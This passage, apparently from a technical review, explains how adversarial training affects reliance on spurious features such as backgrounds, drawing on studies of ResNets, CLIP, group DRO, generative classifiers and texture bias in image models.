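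In this example, even the weakest ℓ2 attack makes it worthwhile to use the spurious feature a little. Shrinking the core weight to 0.93 leaves the predictions slightly too close to zero. Because the two features usually agree, a weight of 0.05 on the spurious feature makes up for much of that, and it raises the norm only from 0.930 to 0.931. Moayeri and colleagues also explain the effect as a game. If a model uses only core features, the attacker can use the whole attack budget on them, but if it also uses spurious features, the attacker has to divide the budget.

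### Why a max-norm attack is different

A max-norm attacker can change every feature by the full limit, because the limit applies to each feature separately. Moving weight from the core feature to the spurious one leaves the sum of the absolute weights unchanged, so the attack can shift the model's output just as much, but the ordinary error increases. The best weights against this attack are therefore (0.93, 0), which ignore the spurious feature.

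This changes if the spurious feature has a larger scale. Suppose we multiply it by 3 and leave the attacker's limit at 0.5. The weights (0.6, 0.133) now give the same predictions that (0.6, 0.4) gave before. The sum of the weights falls from 1 to 0.733, and the adversarial loss falls from 0.46 to 0.30, which is below the 0.32 of the best core-only weights. In this example, the spurious feature becomes worth using once we scale it up by more than 1/0.9, or about 1.11, because a unit of weight on it then recovers more of the core signal than a unit on the core feature.

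Moayeri and colleagues computed the best weights for a similar case with two core and three spurious features. They measured reliance on spurious features as those features' share of the sum of squared weights, which is 31% for the weights (0.6, 0.4). Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, this share grew with ε. Under strong ℓ1 attacks, it levelled off at the proportion of features that are spurious, because the largest weight is smallest when all weights are equal. Under max-norm attacks, the share grew only when the researchers scaled up the spurious features.

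They then weakened the correlations by adding random noise to how the spurious features depend on the core ones. For the max norm, they first tripled the scale of the spurious features. Adversarially trained models that could use all the features were consistently more vulnerable to this change in the correlations than models restricted to core features.

The theorem gives the formula for the loss and proves that the loss has no misleading local minima, but the increase in spurious reliance comes from solving particular cases. The analysis assumes that core and spurious features are separate parts of the input. This is roughly true of a bird and its background, which occupy different pixels, but not of an object's colour and shape, which share the same pixels. The analysis also concerns the exact average loss, whereas a real model learns from a limited number of examples.

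### Tests on twenty adversarially trained networks

To see whether real networks behave this way, Moayeri and colleagues compared twenty adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, released by other researchers, with standard models on five datasets. Half of the adversarially trained classifiers were ResNet-50s and half were ResNet-18s, a smaller version of the same network. For each size, five models had ℓ2 limits from 0.25 to 5 and five had max-norm limits from 0.5/255 to 8/255.

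ObjectNet contains photographs of household objects that workers took in their own homes, with varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. It shares 113 classes with ImageNet. The measure is a model's accuracy on ObjectNet divided by its accuracy on ImageNet. The comparison is the same ratio for ImageNet-C, whose corruptions leave the link between object and background intact.

**RIVAL10** has ten broad classes and outlines of the objects. The researchers add noise to either the object or the background and measure how much accuracy drops. "Relative foreground sensitivity" is the difference between the two drops, adjusted for how well the model withstands noise in general, because adversarial training makes models less sensitive to noise anywhere in an image. A lower value means the model depends less on the object relative to the background.

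**Salient ImageNet-1M** allows a similar test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. It marks the regions of each image that contain core features. The "relative core sensitivity" metric compares the effect of noise inside and outside those regions.

ImageNet-9 groups some ImageNet images into nine broad classes and pastes the objects onto new backgrounds. One version takes each background from another image of the same class, and the other takes it from a random image. The "background gap" is how much lower a model's accuracy is with random backgrounds than with same-class ones.

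**Waterbirds** contains photographs of birds pasted onto pictures of land or water, and the task is to tell land birds from water birds. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) introduced it with 4,795 training images, only 56 of which show water birds on land. The background matches the type of bird in 95% of the training images but only half of the test images. The difference in accuracy between test images with matching and mismatched backgrounds measures how much a model relies on the background.

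| Test | Ten models with ℓ2 limits | Ten models with max-norm limits |
|---|---|---|
| RIVAL10, foreground sensitivity | Falls as the limit grows | Falls |
| Salient ImageNet-1M, core sensitivity | Falls as the limit grows | Does not fall |
| ImageNet-9, background gap | Larger than standard in 9 | Larger than standard in 5 |
| Waterbirds, accuracy gap | Larger than standard in 10 | Larger than standard in 6 |

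On ObjectNet, the ratio was lower for adversarially trained models than for standard ones, while on ImageNet-C it was roughly constant. The gaps on ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds grew almost steadily with the attack limit. In one comparison of ResNet-50s on ImageNet-9 with random backgrounds, the standard model lost 9.7% of its accuracy, and the model trained with an ℓ2 limit of 5 lost 18.9%.

The linear analysis predicts this difference between the two norms, since max-norm attacks should encourage reliance on spurious features only when those features have a large scale. Moayeri and colleagues use the same idea to explain why core sensitivity did not fall for the max-norm models on Salient ImageNet-1M. They conjecture that with 1,000 finely divided classes, a smaller change is enough to make a background resemble that of another class, but they did not measure the scale of the backgrounds.

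### Could lower accuracy explain the results?

Adversarially trained models are less accurate on ordinary images, and less accurate models may depend more on backgrounds however they were trained. *Corner Cases* (2025), which tests how an object's size and position affect ImageNet models, cites earlier work that found that more accurate models rely less on backgrounds. The standard ResNet-50 was 75.8% accurate on ImageNet, and the one adversarially trained with an ℓ2 limit of 5 was 56.1% accurate.

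The ObjectNet result is the most vulnerable to this problem, because dividing by ImageNet accuracy doesn't fully correct for it. According to the line that Recht and colleagues fitted for ImageNetV2, a standard model that scores 76% on ImageNet would score 64.2% on ImageNetV2, a ratio of 0.84. A standard model that scores 56% on ImageNet would score 42.0%, a ratio of 0.75. The less accurate model has a lower ratio even though neither model has any special weakness. If ObjectNet follows a similar trend, less accurate models will have lower ratios there too.

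Effective robustness corrects for accuracy better, since the curve that Taori and colleagues fitted to standard models explained 95% of the variation in ObjectNet results. Effective robustness had a weak negative correlation with resistance to attacks, which is consistent with the result of Moayeri and colleagues, but many of the models used to calculate that correlation had no adversarial training.

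ObjectNet also changes how the object itself looks, because it uses unusual rotations and viewpoints, although Moayeri and colleagues write that it affects only spurious features. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) reports that many ObjectNet images are hard even for people to recognise. It finds that cropping the photographs to the object consistently improves accuracy, so the surroundings do matter, though cropping also removes clutter and enlarges the object. The comparison with ImageNet-C covered noise, blur and digital corruptions but left out weather, including fog, which adversarially trained models handle badly on CIFAR-10.

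ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds are better evidence because they vary the background while keeping the same kinds of objects. Lower accuracy is also a poor explanation for the difference between the norms. Each ℓ2 model has a max-norm counterpart with similar ImageNet accuracy, yet the ℓ2 models showed larger gaps more often. Even the ResNet-50 with the smallest ℓ2 limit had a larger gap on Waterbirds than the standard model, although its ImageNet accuracy was only 1.7 points lower.

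The Waterbirds counts compare each model with the standard model of its own size. A comparison between models of equal accuracy would be more convincing. For example, the ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 limit of 1, which scores 70.4% on ImageNet, could be compared with the standard ResNet-18, which scores 69.8%.

Moayeri and colleagues repeated their tests on 21 more models with six other network designs, including standard models for comparison. The results were similar for ℓ2 training. A wider version of ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 limit of 5 had a background gap on ImageNet-9 that was 50% larger than the standard model's. Some of the wide models trained with max-norm limits had smaller gaps than the standard one, which the researchers attribute partly to these models having less accuracy to lose. They acknowledge that their theory can explain why a model would ignore a spurious feature under max-norm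 training, but not why it would use the feature less than a standard model does.

Other research groups do not appear to have repeated these image tests. Two earlier papers reported reduced core sensitivity in a few ℓ2 models, but they share authors with the 2022 paper. The size of the effect compared with other influences is also uncertain. *Corner Cases* cites a study that found that spurious reliance depends more on a model's training data than on its training method.

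### What a new final layer can show

The models had learned to recognise ImageNet classes, so Moayeri and colleagues had to adapt them before testing them on Waterbirds and RIVAL10. They replaced each network's final layer, which computes the answer as a weighted sum of features from the earlier layers, and trained the new layer on Waterbirds or RIVAL10. They kept the earlier layers fixed, which preserved the features that adversarial training had produced.

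The new final layer learned from unperturbed images, so the Waterbirds result shows that standard training on top of adversarially trained features leads to more reliance on backgrounds. It doesn't show what training a whole network adversarially on Waterbirds would do.

It also leaves open whether the features of the bird have become worse or the final layer just gives them too little weight. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) shows that a network can learn a feature well even when its final layer underuses it. On a synthetic dataset, some standard networks got every image wrong in the group where the spurious feature was misleading, yet a linear classifier could still recover the core feature from their internal features. On Waterbirds, retraining only the final layer to emphasise the bird greatly improved accuracy on the worst group of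 images.

The same retraining could separate the two explanations for adversarially trained models. If retraining the final layer on birds with randomly matched backgrounds closed the gap with standard models, that would mean the earlier layers still represent birds well. If the gap remained, that would mean adversarial training had damaged the features themselves. The ImageNet-9 test doesn't have this problem because it used the models' original final layers and only grouped their answers into nine classes.

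### A shortcut can raise adversarial accuracy

If adversarial training favours some spurious features because they withstand attacks, adding such a feature to the data should make a model harder to attack. Moayeri and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. They made most images in five classes redder and most images in the other five greener by adding 0.25 to the red or green channel, where values range from 0 to 1. They varied the share of images whose tint matched their class, up to 95%, and trained ResNet-18s on the tinted images with standard training. The test images were tinted in the same proportions.

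Accuracy rose as the colour became more reliable, both with and without an attack. Adversarial accuracy rose up to four times as much as ordinary accuracy. Changing the brightness instead of the colour gave a similar result.

This is plausible because the colour change is large. A change of 0.25 is about eight times the common attack limit of 8/255, so an attacker with that limit can't remove it. The colour narrows the possible answers from ten classes to five, and most of that information remains after the attack.

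They found the same pattern with backgrounds, a more realistic shortcut. They fine-tuned ImageNet models on two versions of ImageNet-9, one with backgrounds from the right class and one with random backgrounds, and attacked each model on test images of the same kind. Models were more accurate with backgrounds from the right class, and in nearly all cases this advantage was larger under attack.

These results contradict the general claim that relying on spurious features makes a model vulnerable to attacks. They don't contradict the narrower claim that relying on faint spurious features makes it vulnerable, because these cues are strong, and an attacker could reverse a faint one. The results also don't measure accuracy after a shift. A model that depends on the colour would do worse if the new images had the colours reversed.

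### When max-norm attacks reduce the reliance

*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes conditions under which max-norm attacks make a model rely less on a spurious feature. In its setting, each example has a label of +1 or −1, a core attribute that always equals the label, and a spurious attribute that equals the label with probability ζ. The classifier sees only a noisy measurement of each attribute.

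In the simplest case, each measurement is a single number with a variance of 1. The core measurement is centred on μ₁ or −μ₁, depending on the attribute, and the spurious one on μ₂ or −μ₂. The further apart the two centres are, the easier the attribute is to read. Wang and colleagues call this "separability" and measure it, in this case, by μ². The sign of the measurement gives the attribute correctly 84% of the time when μ = 1 and 98% when μ = 2.

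In the regression of Moayeri and colleagues, the model receives the core features without noise, so the best standard model ignores the spurious ones and adversarial training can only increase their use. Here, the core measurement is noisy, so even a standard classifier benefits from relying on the spurious feature, and adversarial training can reduce or increase that reliance.

Adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attacks change as the model learns. Wang and colleagues therefore replace it with two stages:

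1. They train a linear classifier on unaltered data and use it to compute one perturbation of size ε for each training example.
2. They train a second linear classifier on the perturbed examples with their correct labels.

They then compare the two classifiers on unaltered test data in which the spurious attribute matches the label only half the time.

A max-norm attack on the first classifier moves both measurements by ε towards the wrong label. For examples labelled +1, the average core measurement falls from μ₁ to μ₁ − ε, and the average spurious measurement falls from (2ζ − 1)μ₂ to (2ζ − 1)μ₂ − ε. The smaller average loses a larger share of its value, so the second classifier tends to rely less on the corresponding feature.

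The table shows the two stages for three cases with ε = 0.1. Each stage uses the linear classifier with the highest possible training accuracy.

| μ₁ (core) | μ₂ (spurious) | ζ | Average spurious measurement | Test accuracy, first classifier | Test accuracy, second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.95 | 1.8 | 63.0% | 57.9% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.4 | 83.7% | 83.9% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 96.4% | 96.5% |

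When the spurious feature is easier to read than the core one and matches the label in 95% of the training data, the perturbations increase reliance on it and accuracy falls by five points. When the correlation is weak, or the core feature is easier to read, they reduce reliance on the spurious feature. Wang and colleagues report the same pattern over a wide range of values. They found no consistent improvement for ℓ2 attacks.

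But the gains in these two cases are tiny because the first classifier already made little use of the spurious feature. A classifier that used only the core feature would score 84.1% in the second row and 97.7% in the third. At least in these cases, max-norm perturbations do the most harm when the shortcut is already a serious problem and help only when it is minor.

Wang and colleagues checked their calculations on synthetic data with two numbers per example. They also ran ordinary adversarial training on this data, recomputing the attack at every step, and the results followed the same pattern as in the two-stage version. They did not test images, because separability is hard to measure or control in real data. Their main calculations use an ε of only 0.01, while the centres lie between 0.5 and 3 from zero.

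Every variance is 1 in these calculations, so a feature that is easier to read also has a larger scale. The results therefore can't distinguish the effect of separability from the effect of scale that Moayeri and colleagues described. They may explain why some of the wide max-norm models had smaller background gaps than the standard model, but testing this would require measuring how easily those networks read the objects and the backgrounds.

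### Training on the perturbations alone

In *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on images perturbed and relabelled much as in the random-target experiment of Ilyas and colleagues. Such training leaves a model little to learn from except non-robust features, which adversarial training discourages. Their results suggest that it does not reduce the use of backgrounds, although the opposite of adversarial training might be expected to.

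The experiments used Waterbirds and SpuCoAnimals. In SpuCoAnimals, big dogs mostly appear outdoors and small dogs indoors. The table shows accuracy on unaltered test images from the group the model classifies least accurately, which on Waterbirds is typically water birds on land.

| Training images | Waterbirds | SpuCoAnimals |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 65.0% | 65.6% |
| Perturbed with an ℓ2 limit and relabelled | 56.6% | 56.1% |
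| Perturbed with a max-norm limit and relabelled | 61.7% | 57.5% |

The models trained on perturbations did worse on these groups than the standard model, although the difference for max-norm perturbations on Waterbirds was not much larger than the variation between runs. Their average accuracy on the whole Waterbirds test set was only about 1.5 points lower than the standard model's. They could not have learned the usual link between land and land birds from the visible backgrounds, because the new labels no longer followed it. A likely explanation is that the attacks changed the standard model's internal measures of both the background and the bird, and that the new models learned from both changes.

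The type of perturbation made a large difference. Sadiku and colleagues also tried perturbations that change few pixels and keep the image close to typical images of the target class. A model trained on these scored 76.1% on the worst Waterbirds group, 11 percentage points more than the standard model.

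## Can a model handle natural shift and still fail under small perturbations?

Yes. CLIP, an image-text model that OpenAI released in 2021, loses much less accuracy than standard ImageNet classifiers on several new kinds of images, but an attacker can fool it with changes too small for an ordinary image file to store. CLIP's improvement under natural shift did not make it harder to attack, which suggests that reliance on shortcuts and vulnerability to attacks don't have a single cause.

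CLIP learned from 400 million images paired with text from the web. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a caption. Training makes the two lists similar for matching pairs and dissimilar for mismatched ones. To classify an image, CLIP compares it with captions such as "a photo of a dog", one for each class, and picks the most similar. It can therefore classify ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet, which researchers call zero-shot classification.

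### The same networks under shift and under attack

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP and reports that the model reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under natural shift by up to 75%. In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024) tested CLIP models on seven natural shifts and attacked them. For four of the six CLIP designs, they also tested a standard ImageNet classifier of the same design. The table shows some of their results for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches.

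| Test | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, CLIP | ViT-B/16, standard | ViT-B/16, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 66.9% |
| ImageNetV2 | 62.7% | 52.6% | 74.1% | 62.5% |
| ObjectNet | 35.8% | 39.8% | 51.1% | 53.5% |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 35.1% | 60.5% | 50.9% | 77.8% |
| ImageNet, attacked with a limit of 8/255 | 0.1% | 0% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Median smallest change that fools the model | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

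CLIP's ResNet-50 scored 59.9% on ImageNet and 52.6% on ImageNetV2. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted predicts 46.2% on ImageNetV2 for a standard model with the same ImageNet accuracy, so the CLIP model's effective robustness was about 6 points. For CLIP's ViT-B/16, it was about 8 points. Both CLIP models were still less accurate on ImageNetV2 than their standard counterparts, because their ImageNet accuracy was so much lower. On ImageNet-R, they were more accurate than those counterparts by over 25 points.

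The last two rows come from an attack that takes several small gradient steps and measures the size of a change in max norm. Both kinds of model fail almost completely at 8/255, so the smallest change that fools them is more informative. Consecutive brightness levels in an 8-bit image differ by 1/255, or about 0.004. The median change that fooled CLIP was a quarter of that.

CLIP's lower accuracy may explain part of this difference. If an image that a model already misclassifies counts as needing no change, a less accurate model will have a lower median. But the largest CLIP network that Wang and colleagues tested scored 70.7% on ImageNet, fairly close to the standard ResNet-50, and its median was still 0.001.

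The result also depends on which model is used to compute the attack. When Wang and colleagues computed perturbations on a separate ResNet-152 and applied them to the other models, the standard ResNet-50 lost about 20 points and CLIP's ResNet-50 only about 6. The smaller loss is weak evidence that CLIP is more resistant, because a ResNet-152 probably resembles the standard ResNet-50 more than it resembles CLIP, so its perturbations would transfer better to the standard model. Measuring adversarial accuracy requires attacking the model under test directly.

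These results show that not everything that helps under natural shift also helps against attacks. They don't show that CLIP has stopped using shortcuts, or that non-robust features do no harm under shift. A model can become more accurate on new photographs by adding stable features or giving them more weight, while still using scanner marks and fine patterns.

### What CLIP's training data explains

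CLIP differs from a standard classifier in its data, its captions and its training objective. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) separated these factors in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet training images, then trained one model on the images with their captions and another on the same images with class labels. The captions gave no extra robustness to natural shift.

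In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues took 15 million captioned web images and first trained a network on the images alone. They then searched the captions for the names of ImageNet classes and used the matches as ordinary labels. This method used no language model, but it performed about as well as CLIP training on the same images. They concluded that the more diverse training images cause nearly all of CLIP's effective robustness. The number of images matters much less, as earlier tests with random subsets had shown.

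Effective robustness therefore depends partly on which images we measure the shift from. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) describes a comparison that used those 15 million web images, instead of ImageNet, as the starting distribution. In that comparison, CLIP was not significantly more robust than the other models. ImageNet-R is a large shift for a model trained almost entirely on photographs, but a much smaller one if the training data also included paintings and sketches.

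In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested how much of CLIP's success comes from such images. For each test image, they searched LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, and removed every image that was more similar to the test image than its closest match in ImageNet's training set. CLIP models trained on the remaining images were only slightly less accurate on the corresponding tests, so near-copies of the test images can't explain most of the result.

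But removing near-copies leaves other pictures in the same style. In a follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to separate natural images from renditions. They estimated that renditions made up at least 7.9% of their 200 million LAION images (about 16 million), compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. The data from the earlier experiment still contained at least 6.4% renditions. When they trained CLIP only on natural images, 57 million of them, it did noticeably worse on renditions. Renditions in the training data therefore explain much of the gain on ImageNet-R, but not the gains on ObjectNet and ImageNetV2, which consist of photographs.

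More varied training data can make natural shifts milder, but it doesn't do the same for attacks. The web images used to train CLIP, for example, don't include images perturbed against the weights it will eventually learn.

### CLIP still uses shortcuts

CLIP's accuracy still depends on backgrounds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested OpenAI's CLIP on Waterbirds. CLIP recognised 88.3% of water birds on water but only 70.1% of those on land. For land birds, accuracy was 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water. CLIP was not trained on Waterbirds, so the association must have come from its web data.

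Natural photographs show a similar gap. *SwordBench* (2026) describes CounterAnimal, a set of photographs of 45 kinds of animal, split into those with common backgrounds and those with uncommon ones, such as polar bears on grass. CLIP models are significantly less accurate on the uncommon half. When *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) cropped the images to the animal and replaced the background with grey, gaps of around 10 and 6 points hardly changed for two of the CLIP models, so background isn't always the whole reason. Other differences, such as pose, may also make animals in unusual places harder to recognise.

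Despite these gaps, CLIP may rely on spurious features less than other classifiers. *From What to How* (2025) finds that CLIP is better than linear classifiers at telling true members of a class from images that contain only a spurious cue. *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Contrastive Models through Visual Representations* (2024) reports that CLIP uses spurious features but also represents the core ones, which a linear classifier trained on its internal features can recover.

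CLIP also has a weakness that standard classifiers lack. Wang and colleagues wrote the name of a wrong class in eight places on each ImageNet test image. The standard ResNet-50 was still 68.7% accurate, but CLIP's ResNet-50 fell to 22.6%. The writing is visible, so this is a much larger change than the perturbations in the table. CLIP learned from images and text together, and it responds to a written word much as it responds to the object the word names.

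### Training CLIP to resist attacks

Researchers still use CLIP to study attacks in 2026, partly because many newer systems build on it. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP's ViT-B/16, without special training, averages 61.4% accuracy on eight datasets but falls to 0.0% on every one under a 100-step attack with a limit of 4/255. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) likewise finds that unmodified CLIP has no adversarial robustness at 2/255 or 4/255.

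Adversarial fine-tuning, which continues CLIP's training on attacked images, helps considerably. Dong, Zhang and colleagues compared several versions in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026), using ViT-B/32, a transformer with larger patches. TeCoA matches attacked images to the text for their class, and FARE uses no labels. The paper's own method also trains on broader categories, such as "canine" for a wolf. The table shows average accuracy over 15 datasets after training on ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 1/255.

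| Model | Ordinary images | Attacked, limit 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP before fine-tuning | 64.9% | 7.2% |
| TeCoA | 52.6% | 38.9% |
| FARE | 59.7% | 37.9% |
| Dong and colleagues | 62.1% | 44.3% |

The protection is limited to very small changes. When Dong and colleagues raised the attacker's limit to 4/255, their model's accuracy fell to 9.9%. Training against the larger attacks raised it to 19.0%, but average accuracy on ordinary images fell to 38.8%, far below the original CLIP's.

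None of the 15 datasets is a shifted version of ImageNet, so these results don't show how adversarial fine-tuning affects CLIP's effective robustness. TeCoA barely changed accuracy on ImageNet itself (59.1% before and 58.7% after), but average accuracy on the other 14 datasets fell from 65.3% to 52.2%. The attacks may not explain the whole drop, because *Interpreting CLIP* reports that ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet also reduces CLIP's robustness to natural shifts. Isolating the effect of the attacks would require fine-tuning the same model on ImageNet with and without them, then testing both versions on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet.

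### Training for the worst group

Some training methods target shortcuts directly. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) sorts the training images into groups by label and spurious feature, such as water birds on land. It then minimises the average loss ℓ of whichever group g is worst:

min over θ of max over g of E[ ℓ(x, y; θ) | group g ],

where θ stands for the model's weights. Since no mixture of groups can have a higher average loss than the worst group, this also prepares the model for any change in the groups' proportions. Adversarial training similarly prepares for the worst distribution in a set. But group DRO's set contains only new mixtures of the same images, without any change to the images themselves.

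*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* shows that group DRO alone fails for large networks. A network that fits every training image has almost no training error in any group, so there is almost nothing left to reduce in the worst group. With stronger regularisation, such as a larger penalty on the weights, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on tasks including Waterbirds.

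Last-layer retraining takes less computation, and it greatly improved accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group. It trains a new final layer on data balanced so that the background no longer predicts the label, which requires knowing each image's group. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* includes a version that balances only the classes, without information about backgrounds. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 31.6%, no better than the 32.2% from standard training.

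The cow and camel example shows why such methods don't necessarily help against attacks. Suppose we apply group DRO to groups defined by animal and background. The background is always wrong in two of the four groups, so the best classifier ignores it and takes a majority vote among shape, the fine pattern and the scanner mark. If we also define groups by scanner mark, the best classifier ignores the mark too and follows the fine pattern.

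| Classifier | Training photographs | Zoo photographs | Training photographs, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.3% | 72.5% | 0% |
| Group DRO, background groups | 98.8% | 92.5% | 0% |
| Group DRO, background and scanner groups | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Best adversarial accuracy | 95% | 50% | 95% |

The second classifier gains 20 points at the zoos while still using a shortcut, the scanner mark. The third uses no shortcut, but the attacker can still reverse the fine pattern in every photograph.

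Real networks could behave differently, and evaluations of these methods usually report average and worst-group accuracy without attacking the models. Last-layer retraining in particular seems unlikely to help much, because the new final layer still receives the features that the earlier layers compute, including any that a small change to the image can greatly alter.

### Generative classifiers

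The generative classifiers described earlier need no group labels. For images, *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* uses a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images of a given class. To classify an image, the program does the following:

1. It adds random noise ε to the image x, which gives a noisy image xₜ. The amount of noise depends on t.
2. For each class y, the model estimates the noise as ε̂(xₜ, y).
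3. After repeating this with several samples of noise, the program picks the class with the lowest average of ‖ε̂(xₜ, y) − ε‖².

For text, a language model learns to predict each word of a comment from the preceding words and a marker for the comment's class. The predicted class is the one that makes the whole comment most probable.

The table compares these classifiers with standard ones on four of the paper's five benchmarks. CelebA contains faces labelled by hair colour, with few blond men in the training data. FMoW contains satellite images, and models are tested on images from later years and on the region where they do worst. CivilComments contains online comments labelled as toxic or not. The researchers trained every model from scratch. This helps explain why standard training does much worse on Waterbirds here than it did for Sadiku and colleagues, who used a pretrained network.

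| Benchmark | Ordinary, standard | Ordinary, generative | Worst group, standard | Worst group, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |

The largest gain is on Waterbirds, one of the benchmarks where the generative models follow the usual trend. On CelebA and CivilComments, where the paper reports effective robustness, the generative models are less accurate on ordinary test data but more accurate on the worst group.

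A larger network doesn't seem to explain the gains. Larger standard networks did no better on Waterbirds, and in one comparison on CivilComments the two kinds of classifier were matched in design and size. The paper's explanation is that standard classifiers stop learning too early. CivilComments provides some support for this, since the gradient from the majority of examples quickly faded for the standard classifier but not for the generative one.

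Generative classifiers can still rely on a shortcut. The paper also compares a simple generative method with a standard one on artificial data where the spurious feature matches the label 90% of the time. When the core feature varied little within each class, the generative method gave the spurious feature almost no weight after as few as 16 examples. When the core feature varied more, the generative method did worse than the standard one before and after the shift.

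Even a perfect generative model wouldn't remove the problem. If it assigned every image the exact probability given its label, Bayes' rule would produce the most accurate classifier for the training distribution. In the example of cows and camels, that is the standard classifier, which fails at the zoos. The advantage of generative models must therefore come from how they learn from limited data.

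The paper's main experiments don't include adversarial attacks. It cites other research in which generative classifiers improved adversarial robustness, but those results come from different models, so they can't show whether the classifiers that did better on Waterbirds or CelebA are also harder to attack.

### Treating vulnerability as a shortcut problem

Some researchers address both problems the same way, by making a model insensitive to the features it should ignore. In *Shortcut Invariance*, Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025) first compress each image into a short list of numbers meant to capture separate properties. While training the classifier, they add random noise to each number in proportion to its correlation with the label, and penalise any change in the classifier's output. They prove that, for small noise, this penalises the classifier's sensitivity to each number in proportion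 to the square of that correlation.

The method assumes that shortcuts correlate with the label more strongly than core features do. In the example of cows and camels, the background has a correlation of 0.9 and shape has 0.8, so the assumption holds for those two features. But the fine pattern also has a correlation of 0.9, so the method would penalise this stable feature as heavily as the background.

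Penalties on sensitivity are also an established defence against small changes, but this one applies to the compressed numbers, while an attacker changes pixels. A small change in pixels may still cause a large change in those numbers. Pal and colleagues evaluate the method on coloured digits, standard shortcut benchmarks and Camelyon17, which all test distribution shift.

Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Not to Learn*, measure accuracy under attack and attribute some of the failures to shortcuts. They study adversarial prompt tuning, which trains on attacked images but keeps CLIP's weights fixed and adjusts only the numbers that represent the words around a class name. With perturbations limited to 4/255, the loss under attack stayed stable during training for classes in the training data but rose for new classes. The gap between the attacked and ordinary losses on new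 classes also grew, so the model was becoming more vulnerable to attack on those classes, not just less accurate.

Their proposed cause is "pseudo-robust" features, which withstand attacks on the training classes but don't carry over to others. They illustrate this with two artificial features, a meaningful one whose class centres are 3 units apart in training and a shortcut whose centres are 6 units apart. An attacker must move an image twice as far to reverse the shortcut, so adversarial training favours it, as it favours the background over the fine pattern in the cows and camels example. In the new classes, the shortcut's relation to the label is reversed, and accuracy under attack falls to zero. But a classifier that relies mainly on the shortcut would misclassify most of these new examples even without an attack, so this toy case mainly shows a failure under shift.

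As a remedy, Chen and colleagues train several decoy prompts to classify attacked images while differing from ordinary descriptions of the classes. They then train the main prompt to point in a direction unrelated to the decoys. Across 15 datasets, they report better accuracy under attack on new classes than earlier methods.

Both the main prompt and the decoys learn from attacked images, so any improvement over unmodified CLIP could come from adversarial training alone. A fairer comparison is with ordinary adversarial prompt tuning, which also uses attacked images. If the decoy method did better, that would support using decoys, but it wouldn't prove that they had captured shortcuts. To test whether removing shortcuts is enough by itself, researchers would have to train the prompts and decoys only on unaltered images and then attack the trained model.

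## Is texture a non-robust feature, a shortcut or neither?

Texture can be a non-robust feature, a shortcut, both or neither, depending on how strong the pattern is, what an attacker may change and where the new images come from. Researchers nevertheless cite texture as an example of both kinds. Anilkumar Girija (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning*, treats convolutional networks' preference for texture as shortcut learning. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, discuss texture and non-robust features as similar explanations for errors on corrupted images.

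Texture must predict an object's class to be either a non-robust feature or a shortcut. It is non-robust only if a small change to the image can also make it indicate the wrong class, and relying on it is a shortcut only if its link to the class breaks under a shift in the data where the intended rule would still work. Most experiments on texture measure whether networks rely on it more than on shape, rather than testing either of these conditions.

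### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) reported the best-known experiment in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, two years before the paper on shortcut learning. They defined a texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, such as elephant skin or many bottles side by side. They gave pictures of objects the textures of other classes, using a program that keeps the content of one picture and copies the local patterns of another. One of the resulting images has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant.

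They made 1,280 such "cue-conflict" images from 16 categories. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and picked a category by clicking on an icon. The networks had learned ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the researchers translated their answers into the same 16 categories. The shape bias is

shape bias = N(shape) / (N(shape) + N(texture)),

where N(shape) and N(texture) count the answers that match the shape and the texture. If a network answers "cat" for 200 cat-shaped images and names the texture for 700 others, its shape bias is 200/900, or 22%. The formula ignores all other answers.

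| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
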